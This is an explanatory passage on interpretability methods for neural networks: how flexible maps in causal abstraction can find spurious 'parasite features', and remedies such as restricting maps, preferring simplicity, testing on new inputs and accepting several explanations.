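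The most flexible maps reached an IIA above 80% even on MLPs with random weights. On language models with random weights, they reached 100% for a task that requires working out which of two people receives something. These models could not do the task, so this result goes beyond what the theorem covers.

But a match was hard to learn for the account based on the identity of the first object, where the IIA stayed around 50% even with nonlinear maps. Additional experiments suggested that this was because the maps were too small rather than because the information was missing.

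### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, but each restriction assumes something about how networks represent variables. If we assign each variable its own group of neurons, we assume that neurons are the right units. This stricter requirement is called constructive causal abstraction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes it from agreement under interventions alone, which does not establish where each variable is represented. If we allow rotations, we assume that variables correspond to directions. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe this, but cite growing evidence that some features are not linear.

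Even linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched a language model for the absurd rule that male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones ("the woman are"). The model doesn't follow this rule, but a linear map still made the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

In a made-up example with two activations, the first represents gender, with -1 for male and 1 for female, and has no outgoing weights. The second makes the verb plural if it is above 0, but it is always -0.5 because all the subjects are singular.

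- Male base: (-1, -0.5)
- Female source: (1, -0.5)
- Base after an exchange along the diagonal direction (1, 1): (0, 0.5)

The verb becomes plural, although the gender activation affects nothing in the original network. The exchange itself creates the connection by using a direction that combines the two activations. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

They found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that can add two-digit numbers. Many people would expect it to have a variable for carrying a one. Such a variable had not been found using rotations, but the exchanges worked with a slightly more flexible linear map. When the researchers removed the two dimensions this map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. These dimensions therefore seem hardly necessary, although other parts of the model may have compensated for their loss.

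Plotting the activations can also help distinguish genuine features from the parasite features. With a genuine feature, such as the number of the subject, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. With the parasite features, the inputs differ along one direction, but the output changes along a roughly perpendicular one.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Makelov and colleagues had earlier called some interventions illusory because they relied on directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may lie partly along such directions. *Parasite Features* objects instead that the two directions are unrelated in normal use, but acknowledges that this independence is hard to define.

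A tighter restriction on DAS might help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a layer's representations using linear maps that cannot increase the length of an activation vector. A similar limit would rule out maps that magnify small differences, but some parasite features would remain possible, because the proof in *Parasite Features* also covers rotations, under stricter conditions.

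### Preferring the simplest explanation

Another approach is to accept the explanation with the fewest parts or the simplest map, on the assumption that the network itself works in a simple way. Language model experiments by Sutter and colleagues give this assumption some support. In a model with 410 million parameters, a complex map matched the algorithm perfectly even before training, while simpler maps succeeded only as training progressed. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. But the researchers know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is acceptable for a given gain in accuracy.

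Simplicity did not single out one explanation in the networks Méloux et al. studied, and they doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more neuron. He et al. had clearer results in some language models, where they looked for the smallest set of attention heads (the parts of an attention layer) that carried the answer to a task. In each of five models that differed only in their random starting point, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient. But with a stricter threshold of 95% successful exchanges, some of these models needed three heads, so the smallest explanation depends on the score we require.

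Confirming a score close to the threshold also takes more exchanges. He and colleagues proved that the average number needed is at least log(1/α)/D, where α is the accepted risk of a false claim and D measures how clearly each exchange distinguishes the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. To show with a 5% risk of error that more than 90% of exchanges succeed, we need at least about 180 exchanges on average if the true rate is 95%, and about 800 if it is 92.5%. Such a result confirms that one set of components works, but doesn't rule out others.

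### Testing on new inputs

A map that only memorises its training examples should fail on new ones. In the language task, Sutter and colleagues found that nonlinear maps had a low IIA when the test used names that did not occur in training. This is good evidence against those maps, but other flexible maps in their experiments worked on unseen data. The new inputs probably have to differ from the training examples in a way that memorisation cannot handle.

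This approach assumes that we know which inputs the account should cover. For the two-XOR network, the account "both pairs differ" is right for every input the network was built to receive, but it would fail a test on inputs such as (2, -2, 1, 1).

### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether we need a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, several explanations of a network could be acceptable if each lets us predict or control the network's behavior. This assumes that prediction and control are all we want, and that the explanations agree wherever we rely on them.

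The second assumption can fail. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the procedure for finding circuits in a model, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.
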